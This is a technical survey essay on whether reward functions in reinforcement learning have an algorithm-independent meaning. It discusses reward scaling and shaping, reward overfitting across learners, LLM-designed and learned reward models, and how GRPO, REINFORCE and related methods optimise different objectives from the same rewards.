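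Pure scaling leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the evidence on whether it affects learning is mixed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, multiplied the rewards by various constants for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as the forces on a robot's joints. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, DDPG failed to learn in settings with constants below 0.01. The effects were inconsistent across environments and changed with layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found that rescaling did not improve DDPG, although earlier work had reported that it was very sensitive to scale. These results are compatible, since a moderate constant may have no effect while an extreme one prevents learning.

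### Guarantees that the training software can break

A changing potential is no longer guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the software updates only one of the two potentials in a stored shaping term. Storing both original potentials with each step avoids this, but Bahrpeyma points out that it does not give the learner a stable target. The network's target values keep changing because each batch from the replay buffer, where the software keeps old steps, mixes shaping from many different times. The best policy stays the same, but the network may have more trouble finding it. One remedy would be to hold the potential fixed for a while and empty the buffer before each change, though this would discard data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares the options.

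Reward normalization can do more damage. Software often subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running measure of spread. Subtracting an average shifts every reward by about the same amount, which can change the best policy if runs can end. Dividing by a fixed number is harmless, but a changing divisor can stop the shaping terms from canceling. With γ = 0.9, an agent that enters a state with potential 10 receives 9, and when it leaves one step later it loses 10, which discounting reduces to 9. If the divisor doubles between the two steps, the agent loses only 4.5, so visiting the state yields a net gain of 4.5. Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring, and perhaps normalizing, the task reward and the shaping separately.

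### Whether speed is part of the meaning

Defenders of the ranking view can reply that learning speed is not part of what a reward function means. On this account, clipping, a constant shift in a task with several exits, and a changing divisor can change the meaning because they can change which policy is best, whereas starting values, correct shaping and the scale of the rewards affect how soon a learner finds a good policy. A designer who wants faster learning should therefore adjust the optimizer. The comparison with compilers supports this reply. Leroy's theorem does not cover execution time, and C programmers can use the keyword `register` to request fast access to a variable without changing the program's results. Potential-based shaping could be a similar hint to the learner.

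A learner that runs out of time returns a policy that looks finished, unlike a slow program, which is visibly still running. In Müller and Kudenko's grid, the stuck agents moved back and forth far from the goal, although the shaping was meant to lead them there. Müller and Kudenko expect that the agents would have found the goal with unlimited training. In the two-state task with the faulty bonus, the agent also moved back and forth, but there it was the best policy under the reward it was given. Someone who saw only the trained agents could not tell which of them had a faulty reward function.

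More training can sometimes show whether a learner is merely slow or its target has changed. Some of Müller and Kudenko's runs with the wrong shift began to improve towards the end of their 250,000 steps, which suggests that they were slow. But if the time needed doubles with every added state, a task with 60 states takes about 10¹⁸ steps, which is too many to run. In a small grid, the designer can compute the best policy exactly and compare it with the learned one. Without such a reference, a designer with a fixed training budget cannot tell the two cases apart from the result alone, although the distinction is still valid in theory.

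## Do reward functions tuned for one algorithm work with another?

Designers usually tune a reward function by training an agent on it, looking at the result and changing the numbers. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92% said they had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. Each trial uses one algorithm with particular settings and a fixed amount of training, so the best-performing function may work only with that setup.

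Booth and colleagues call such a function overfit. The term comes from supervised learning, where a model can match its training data closely and still fail on new data. They define a "learning context" as an algorithm, its settings and an environment without a reward function. Let D be a range of learning contexts, and D₁ the part of it in which the designer ran tests. A reward function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ such that

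average task metric with r₁ > average task metric with r₂, over D₁

average task metric with r₁ < average task metric with r₂, over D

The definition needs a task metric that is separate from the reward, as the optimal reward problem does. It also defines overfitting relative to D. A designer who will only use DDQN loses nothing by overfitting to DDQN, but overfitting can badly mislead a researcher who compares algorithms. For example, a researcher might tune a reward function for an algorithm, then remove one component of the algorithm to see whether it mattered. If the agent gets worse, the component may be useful, or the reward function may just suit the full algorithm better.

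### Thousands of reward functions in one grid world

The test task was a version of the grid world in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function assigns one number to each of four states, in this order: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. Written this way, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1].

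For Q-learning, the researchers chose each number in a reward function from nine values between −1 and 1 and left out functions that obviously favored drinking forever, which left 5,196. They trained ten agents on each function for 2,000 episodes, under several discount factors and learning rates. Neural networks were too slow for a test of this size, so they compared algorithms on 107 reward functions written by human experts. They trained agents on these for 5,000 episodes with Q-learning, DDQN, A2C and PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

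In each learning context, they ranked the reward functions by the total number of fed steps during training. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is roughly the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Reward functions | Learning contexts compared | τ |
|---|---|---|
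| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | Discount factors 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | Learning rates 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | A2C and DDQN | −0.01 |
| 107 | PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| 107 | DDQN and Q-learning | −0.06 |
| 107 | A2C and Q-learning | −0.08 |

A τ of 0.07 means that two rankings put about 53.5% of pairs in the same order, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Even the rankings for PPO and A2C, both policy-gradient methods, matched on only about 62.5% of pairs.

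The best reward function also differed in five of the six comparisons between algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C. For both, the best of the 107 functions was the task metric itself, so following the textbook advice to reward only what you want would have worked better than anything else the experts tried.

The reward function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In the 30 further runs, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and about 15,000 with A2C, so the gap fell by nearly half. Some shrinkage was likely because the researchers had picked the most extreme case. In the Q-learning experiments, the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 fed steps with a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 with 0.99, across 1,000 further runs for each discount factor.

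### Reasons for caution about the correlations

These reruns are strong evidence that a reward function can do well in one learning context and badly in another. The low correlations are harder to interpret. With ten agents per function, luck must account for some of the disagreement between rankings, and the size of the drop in the DDQN score suggests that it can account for a lot. The natural baseline would be the τ between two batches of runs with the same algorithm and settings. With only 107 functions, the estimates also cannot distinguish a weak correlation from none.

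The choice of reward functions probably lowers the correlations too. All 107 had to encode the task in the easier layouts, meaning that the best policy under each one was also best by the task metric. If the set had included functions that reward starvation, those would have ranked at the bottom for every capable algorithm, and the rankings would have agreed more. The result applies to choosing among plausible reward functions, which is the choice designers face. It doesn't show that an algorithm's response to reward functions in general is arbitrary.

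A defender of the ranking view would also set aside the three comparisons between discount factors, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. But τ was still only 0.11 between learning rates, and the learning rate cannot change which policy is best.

The score is a more serious problem for conclusions about meaning. It counts the steps the agent spends fed over all of training, so an agent that learns an excellent policy late can score the same as one that learns a mediocre policy early. This is the right measure for the optimal reward problem, which scores whole lifetimes. For the ranking view, one would want to know which policy each algorithm ended up with and whether more training would have closed the gap. Booth and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied a single domain, where the true task metric was known and easy to write down.

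### What thirty experts did

The 107 functions came from a study in which 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, 17 of them PhD students, had an hour to train the best agent they could. They chose the reward function, the algorithm and its settings, and explained their reasoning as they worked. The designers of the ten best agents got a $10 bonus. Any of the available algorithms could learn from [0, 0, 1, 1], but 97% of the participants shaped the reward anyway. They tried 4.1 reward functions on average.

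A reward function can go wrong in two distinct ways. It can fail to encode the task, so that even a perfect optimizer would produce the wrong behavior. It can also be overfit, in which case its best policy may be fine but some learners do badly with it.

Booth and colleagues tested whether each expert's final reward function was valid by computing an approximately optimal policy for it and checking whether that policy did as well on the task metric as the one computed for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the experts had a valid reward function, but only 47% did when the two were as far apart as possible.

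Under one expert's function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], the best policy can depend on how far the food is from the water. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.5 per step. In the smaller version of the grid, the food can be nine steps away. With a 0.1 chance of thirst at each step, the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty only 39% of the time. Counting the failed trips and the thirsty walks back, going for food earns roughly 0.4 per step, so the best policy is to stay at the water. If the food is three steps away, the agent reaches it without becoming thirsty 73% of the time and earns roughly 0.67 per step, so the best policy is to go for food.

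The experts' comments suggest that such mistakes came from rating how good each state was, which 83% of them did. Being hungry but not thirsty seems better than being both, so experts gave it a higher reward, often a positive one. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, which makes even a small positive reward dangerous in a state the agent can stay in forever. One of them warned that the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water".

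To test for overfitting, the researchers took the 22 experts who had tried several reward functions and whose final one was valid at least in the easier layouts. They ran every function each expert had tried with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the expert's own algorithm and settings. An expert counted as having overfit if, with any of the three, a discarded function beat the final one by at least 20,000 fed steps, an average of four per episode. By this measure, 15 of the 22 (68%) had overfit. One of them had tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031.

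I put less weight on the 68% than on the 47%. The test gives each expert several chances to fail, and it doesn't check that the final function was better in the expert's own setup, as the formal definition requires, so an expert who simply made a poor choice would also count toward the 68%. In the example, some of the difference may be due to the much larger rewards, which the expert's own settings might have handled better.

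Booth and colleagues recommend that practitioners define two reward functions, one as part of the task and one as a setting of the learner. Each would serve one of the two purposes that Bratman and colleagues distinguished. The second would need tuning along with the learner's other settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, found that an algorithm's settings and its reward function often depend on each other, so neither can be fully optimized without good values for the other. They propose a method that searches for both together.

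### Reward functions written by language models

Reward functions found by automated trial and error still depend on the learner. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 read a simulated environment's source code and a task description, then write 16 reward functions as programs. It trains a policy on each program that runs and scores the policy with the task metric. It then gives GPT-4 the best program, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and asks for 16 improved versions. Five independent runs of five rounds each produce up to 400 candidates per task. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 robotics tasks.

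For the final comparison, Ma and colleagues trained every reward function with the same implementation of PPO, using settings that others had tuned to make the human-written rewards work well, which put the machine-written ones at a disadvantage. But Eureka also selected its rewards by how well they performed with PPO, so in Booth and colleagues' terms the 83% is a result about D₁. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and cite Booth and colleagues' finding as one reason for showing GPT-4 how training went, so that it can adapt the reward to how the algorithm responds.

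Later systems have kept this design. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) evaluates its candidates using PPO with default settings. The method in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does a short PPO run on each draft, has the language model revise the reward if the success rate is too low, and then does a full PPO run on the result. According to *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), the average machine-written candidate fails, and finding a good one takes several runs. Picking the best of many candidates using a single learner is likely to overfit the reward to that learner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes how researchers are also extending the search to other parts of the setup, such as what the agent observes. That may well produce better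 agents, but it ties the reward function even more closely to the rest of the setup.

### Training a new agent on a learned reward

When a system learns a reward function from human comparisons, the agent it is training usually supplies the behavior that people compare. The system trains the agent on its current estimate of the reward, asks people which of two clips of the agent's behavior is better, updates the estimate, and repeats. The learned reward function may therefore be less portable between algorithms than it seems, even though people can judge the clips without knowing anything about the agent.

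In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze the learned reward estimate and trained a new agent on it from scratch. They simulated the judgments using a known true reward, so they could measure how well both agents really did. On HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, the new agent could still fail even though it used the same algorithm and settings as the original. As the original agent's training budget rose from 1 million to 8 million steps, it ran better but the new agents ran worse.

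The researchers hypothesize that a well-trained agent produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad running to good running, which is where a new agent has to begin. This is consistent with the data, since the clips from the runs with small budgets covered a much wider range of quality.

Their grid-world experiment shows a different failure. They computed the new agent's policy directly from the learned reward, so slow learning could not have caused it. The learned reward contained false peaks in parts of the grid that the original agent rarely visited. The original agent did well because it never found these peaks, while the computed policy led straight to them. As the ranking view holds, the reward function itself was wrong, and the original agent's limits had hidden the error. Averaging five separately trained reward networks lowered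 the false peaks, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeated the test on proxy rewards that the researchers had corrected with feedback. In simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, new agents with different random seeds came close to the best possible performance, but the glucose agent got worse with much longer training. The paper recommends training a new agent for the same number of steps as during the repair, so anyone who reuses the reward function also needs to know that number.

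### How an accurate reward model can be a poor one to train on

Developers of language models often reuse reward models, the networks that score responses, because many are freely available. Benchmarks rank them mostly by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the right order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that accuracy is not enough, because training also depends on how far apart the scores are for the responses that a particular language model tends to write. They measure this with the reward variance. For a prompt x and a language model π, it is

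Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄)²], with y drawn from π

where r̄ is the average score of the model's responses to x.

Suppose a reward model correctly ranks four possible responses to a prompt, with scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.90 and 0.92. One language model writes the first or the third response, each half the time. Its average score is 0.5, every response is 0.4 above or below that, and the variance is 0.16. Another language model writes the first or the second, also each half the time. Its responses are only 0.01 above or below its average, and the variance is 0.0001. Since the size of a policy-gradient update scales with how far a score is from the average, the second model's updates are 40 times smaller, even though the reward model is the same. Multiplying all the scores by 40 would correct this for the second model but make the first model's updates far too large.

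Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The minimum applies to raising the true reward as well as the reward model's own scores. They also constructed pairs of reward models where each works quickly for one group of language models and arbitrarily slowly for another. Each reward model gives a high score to a single good response, which the language models in its slow group almost never write.

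In their experiments, the researchers used a large reward model as the true reward. They squeezed its scores together without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores for responses from the language model Pythia-2.8B had a variance of 0.111. Five ordinary reward models had variances between 0.314 and 0.630 but ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's responses correctly. Pythia improved significantly more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the ordinary reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself, but this advantage disappeared with longer training. When the researchers trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the language model.

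A reward model that slows training still ranks policies as it did before, so a defender of the ranking view can again say that only speed has changed. But speed has a large effect on the final model, because developers normally train for only a few passes. They do so partly because longer training against an imperfect reward model can make the true reward fall.

### Selecting responses and training on them

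A reward model can also improve a language model's output without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters here, and Razin and colleagues note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared the two uses. For 113 reward models, the score on their accuracy benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. They then used 17 reward models to train one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Three of the 17 were poor by design. The others divide into groups as follows (the last two columns are averages over different sets of tasks, so they are comparable only down the column):

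| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 selection | After PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 2 built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The language model scored 54.1 before training. The reward models built on Llama were the best at selecting responses but nearly useless for training, even though Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same base model. Within the Tulu group, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but results after training were nearly the same. Changing the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap. Three reward models and one starting model are a small sample, and the cause is uncertain. It could be low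 reward variance or errors on kinds of responses that the reward model never saw in training.

A difference in size between the reward model and the model being trained is apparently less of an obstacle. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports training one 7-billion-parameter language model with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, using the same recipe each time. The largest reward model gave the best results on a chat benchmark that corrects for style, while the smallest tended to reward longer answers.

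Better measures of reward model accuracy have so far helped only a little in predicting which reward model will raise the true reward most. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore mistakes that should do little harm to the language model being trained. This usually improved the predictions, but the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative.

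Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's data and training method to their own language model instead of downloading the finished network. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further and keeps updating the reward model during training with information from the language model it is scoring, so the reward model isn't meant for any other learner.

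The same training recipe produces a reward function with different preferences when it is applied to a different base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. On average, five of the Gemma group's ten top answers were about relationships with others, such as "Love", and none were about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama group averaged 3.67 answers about relationships and 2.33 about achievement or freedom. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data with identical settings, and they traced it to the base models. One-word answers are an artificial test, and the effect on longer responses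 may be smaller. Still, a developer who moves from Llama to Gemma must choose between keeping the old reward model, which may train the new language model badly, and rebuilding it, which changes what it rewards.

### Fixed rules and different starting models

A reward made of fixed rules avoids this problem because its scores don't depend on a base model. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes training language models to use software tools with a weighted sum of five rule-based scores. The researchers kept the same weights for four Qwen and Granite models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but they had to adjust the optimizer to each model by tuning the learning rate. The rates they chose differed by a factor of 20. At the highest rate, the Qwen2.5 and Granite models got sharply worse on multi-turn tasks. The researchers trained all four models with GRPO, which scores each response against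 others to the same prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward would work with another algorithm.

Even with the same training algorithm, the best reward can depend on the starting model. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to write responses that satisfy two constraints, such as starting with a verb. One reward function gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. If the model was already much more likely to satisfy one constraint than the other, the partial-credit reward could teach it only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. Both rewards tended to work if the model was about equally likely to satisfy either constraint at the start.

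Their theory explains how partial credit can hold a learner back. In a simplified model of training, the score that determines a response's probability grows at a rate of

π(y) · [r(y) − V]

where π(y) is the current probability of response y and V is the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. V is then −0.62. The rate is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best response and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one, about 17 times faster. The mediocre response takes over, and once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and progress nearly stops. If the designer gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the best response grows. That misstates how good the mediocre response is, but the learner gets to the best one much sooner. For a model that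 started with the best response at 20% and the mediocre one at 1%, the accurate rewards would have caused no such delay.

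## Do algorithms given the same reward pursue the same objective?

In most of the comparisons so far, a slower learner might have caught up with a faster one after more training. But some pairs of algorithms have updates that would lead to different policies from the same rewards, however long they trained.

### Two paths along a cliff

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives a simple example. An agent has to cross a 4 × 12 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, and the ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step earns −1. Stepping off the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, so the best policy is to walk along the cliff's edge, which takes 13 steps. Going by the top row takes 17.

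Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with a similar algorithm called Sarsa. Both agents take a random action 10% of the time and otherwise take the action with the highest Q-value. The Q-learning agent learns a path along the edge of a cliff, while the Sarsa agent learns a longer path further from the edge. The Sarsa agent collects more reward during training because the Q-learning agent sometimes falls off.

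The algorithms differ only in how they value the next state when they correct a table entry:

Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

An agent walking along the cliff edge with four directions to choose from has a 2.5% chance per step of randomly stepping off. Over ten cells, it has about a 22% chance of falling, which loses 100 points and sends it back to the start. Taking the four extra steps along the top row loses far fewer points. Sarsa's values include the penalty for falling because its updates use the agent's actual next action, which is sometimes the step off the cliff, whereas Q-learning's updates always use the value of the best next action and so leave the penalty out.

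Q-learning therefore estimates what the agent would earn if it stopped exploring, and Sarsa estimates what it earns while exploring. If the rate of random actions falls gradually to zero, both agents learn to walk along the edge. Otherwise, the edge path is better if the designer will run the agent without random actions, and the detour is better if the agent will keep exploring. To apply the ranking view, the designer would have to say whether the reward function ranks all policies or only those that act at random a tenth of the time.

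### The discount factor that many programs leave out

In the corridor, the policy-gradient update gave the three steps to the goal weights of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Those weights don't quite follow from the definition of the discounted return. The direction in which the expected discounted return rises fastest includes a further factor of γᵗ for the update at step t:

γᵗ · Gₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

With this factor, all three weights become 0.81. Most software leaves the factor out, partly because it would give late steps almost no weight. With γ = 0.99, the factor at step 500 is less than 0.01.

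Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that for any γ below 1, there are tasks where the shortened update is not the gradient of any function, so in those tasks it is not gradient ascent on some other objective either.

In their example, the agent first decides whether to continue and then whether to collect a reward of 1. If it continues with probability a and then collects with probability b, the expected discounted return is γab. The slope of this function is γb in the direction of a and γa in the direction of b. The shortened update uses γb and a instead. If some function had those slopes, starting at a = b = 0 and raising a to 1 and then b to 1 would increase it by 0 + 1 = 1. Raising b first and then a would increase it by 0 + γ = γ. The change in a function between two points can't depend on the route, so no function has these slopes when γ < 1.

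In this example, the shortened update still increases both probabilities, so the agent ends up with the best policy, but in another example it ends up with the worst. There, the agent makes choices in sequence but has to use the same probabilities in every state. Always choosing the first action earns 1, then −2, then 100. Always choosing the second earns −1, then 2, then −100. The first action therefore has the higher total reward, and it also has the higher discounted return, which counts only the first reward because γ = 0. The shortened update compares immediate rewards at each step and gives every step full weight. The first action is ahead by 2 at the first step and behind by 4 at the second, so the policy shifts towards the second action until the agent almost always chooses it. The missing factor would have given the second step a weight of 0. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity,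 but they note that similar examples exist for γ = 0.99 in long tasks.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including A2C, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic. All eight leave out the factor, and only one of the original papers points this out. Two of the papers misstate which gradient their algorithm follows. In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas caution that their theorem covers only the basic update, since the full algorithms contain other parts, such as stored steps and entropy bonuses.

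The effect is probably small in many applications. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the shortened update as an approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return, and shows that the error is at most proportional to 1 − γ. Nota and Thomas accept that methods without the factor work well in practice, and leave open why. But an engineer who gives A2C and DDQN the same reward function and the same γ may be giving them slightly different objectives.

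### Three ways to use a right-or-wrong reward

The missing factor makes no difference in single-step tasks, and language-model training often treats a whole response as one action. The objectives can still differ in this setting because each algorithm scales its updates differently.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) considers a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The algorithm samples a group of responses, assigns each a weight, and changes the parameters by the weighted average of ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes response y more likely. The weights determine which function of p the algorithm maximizes.

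REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, weights each response's ∇ log π(y) by its reward. Only correct responses contribute, so the average update is the sum of π(y) ∇ log π(y) over all correct responses y. Because ∇ log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y), this is the sum of ∇π(y), which is the gradient of p, the probability of a correct response, so REINFORCE performs gradient ascent on p itself.

Rejection sampling discards the incorrect responses and averages over the correct ones. This divides the previous result by p:

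∇p / p = ∇ log p

The result is exact if the algorithm keeps sampling until it has enough correct responses, and approximate if it stops after a fixed number.

GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a large group, subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged. The standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward is √(p(1 − p)), so the expected update is

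∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇ (2 arcsin √p)

In each case, the algorithm does gradient ascent on the average over prompts of some increasing function h(p). This is the same as REINFORCE with an extra weight of h′(p), the slope of h, on each prompt. The weights below for GRPO with small groups come from substituting numbers into Davis and Recht's general formula.

| Method | h(p) | Weight at p = 0.1 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.9 |
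|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | in between | 2.33 | 1.86 | 2.33 |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights matter when a change to the model helps with one prompt and hurts with another. Suppose the model answers a hard prompt correctly 10% of the time and a medium one 50% of the time, and a change would move these rates to 12% and 47%. The average success rate would fall from 30% to 29.5%, so the change is bad under REINFORCE's objective. It is clearly good under the logarithm (10 × 0.02 against 2 × 0.03) and slightly good under GRPO's objective with large groups (3.33 × 0.02 against 2 × 0.03). The three objectives rank the two models differently, although the reward function is the same.

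Settings that look like technical details can also change the objective. With groups of two, GRPO has the same expected update as REINFORCE, so an engineer who increases the group size to reduce noise also moves the objective towards the arcsine. GRPO implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Davis and Recht show that the larger this constant is, the closer the objective is to p.

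The choice of prompts has a similar effect. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) points out that every rule for sampling prompts corresponds to an objective, and that GRPO's arcsine objective assumes uniform sampling. Sampling each prompt with a probability proportional to √(p(1 − p)) would cancel GRPO's weight and make the objective p again.

### Whether the difference disappears at the optimum

Davis and Recht don't find this alarming. With a single prompt, every increasing h gives the same optimization problem, because a higher p is always better. With many prompts, the best possible result is p = 1 on all of them, whatever h is. A model flexible enough to reach that point would have the same optimum under all three methods, so h would affect only the path to it. They compare choosing h to choosing between two standard loss functions for training classifiers, which give similar results with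 enough data. They see no general reason to prefer any h over p itself, and expect the best choice to depend on the task.

This is the strongest argument that the algorithms share an objective, but it depends on the model reaching the optimum. A model that still fails on some prompts when training stops has made trade-offs like the one between 10% and 50%, and h affected them. For such a model, the argument implies only that the difference would eventually have disappeared.

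The shared optimum is also not unique. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that every policy that produces only correct responses gets the maximum score. A model that always repeats one correct answer scores the same as a model that produces all the correct answers in varied proportions. The reward function doesn't distinguish between these policies, so which one training produces depends on the optimizer.

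### Choosing the function on purpose

Several groups now treat h as something to choose. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method called MaxRL that aims for log p, on the grounds that this is the usual objective in supervised learning. The logarithm expands into a series:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k independent attempts all fail. Raising log p therefore means reducing the chance of failing once, plus half the chance of failing twice in a row, and so on. REINFORCE keeps only the first term. MaxRL samples N responses and divides by the number of correct ones instead of by N, so its expected update matches the first N terms. A prompt with p = 0.1 then gets a weight of 3.4 with 4 responses and 8.1 with 16. Extra samples in REINFORCE only reduce noise, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer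 to log p.

The researchers compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that uses the other responses in the group as a baseline. In a maze task with a small model and a practically unlimited supply of new mazes, RLOO with 128 attempts per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. On a fixed set of school mathematics problems, RLOO and GRPO reached their best success rates after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL overtook them at around 30 passes and ended with a higher success rate.

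They also trained two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on harder mathematics. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four main benchmarks. The GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many attempts as the MaxRL models to have the same chance of at least one correct answer. The researchers conjecture that GRPO loses variety partly because its weight rises again on easy prompts (3.33 at p = 0.9).

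These results count against the idea that h hardly matters in practice, since the methods used the same rewards and differed mainly in how they scaled them. They also complicate the ranking view, because RLOO directly optimizes the average success rate but had a lower success rate than MaxRL, which optimizes a different objective. As with the rewards that Sorg and colleagues fitted to limited agents, the stated objective was not the best one to train on.

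*ANCORA* (2026) reports no large or consistent difference in final performance between GRPO's scaling and a logarithmic scaling, though this result comes from early runs that were not a controlled comparison. *RL2ML* (2026) describes a continuous family of objectives that runs from p through log p to functions that favor hard prompts even more. It finds that being close to log p is not sufficient reason to choose an objective, because the best choice depends on the validation metric and the model's current state. Objectives that favor hard prompts more than log p does also make the updates noisier.

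*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the algorithm's own objective but checks its effect. After each update, the method measures whether the average reward rose compared with recent batches, then reinforces or weakens that update accordingly. This improved results with PPO, GRPO and several related algorithms. The paper takes the plain average reward as the real goal, the textbook convention, and treats everything else as a means to it.

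### Three levels of reward

GRPO at least follows the gradient of some function when rewards are right-or-wrong, but it may not when rewards have more than two levels. *ODRPO* (2026) shows that for groups of two and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the updates of both GRPO and MaxRL fail the test that Nota and Thomas used, so neither update is the gradient of any function.

Adding up GRPO's slope as a model changes gives a total that depends on the route. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference in reward into +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one. If a model starts out always writing a response with reward 1, and probability then moves gradually from that response to one with reward 3, the total rise is 1. If the probability moves first to a response with reward 2 and then to the one with reward 3, each stage adds 1, for a total of 2. REINFORCE's objective,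 the expected reward, rises by 2 on either route.

*ODRPO* reports that the inconsistency shrinks as groups get larger but does not vanish. In this example, the response with reward 3 still wins in the end because it beats both others. But there is no function h, so we can't describe GRPO here as maximizing a transformed version of the reward.

### A penalty that moves the end point

If training includes the usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy, different algorithms can reach different trade-offs between reward and closeness to that policy, even on a single prompt with a fully flexible model.

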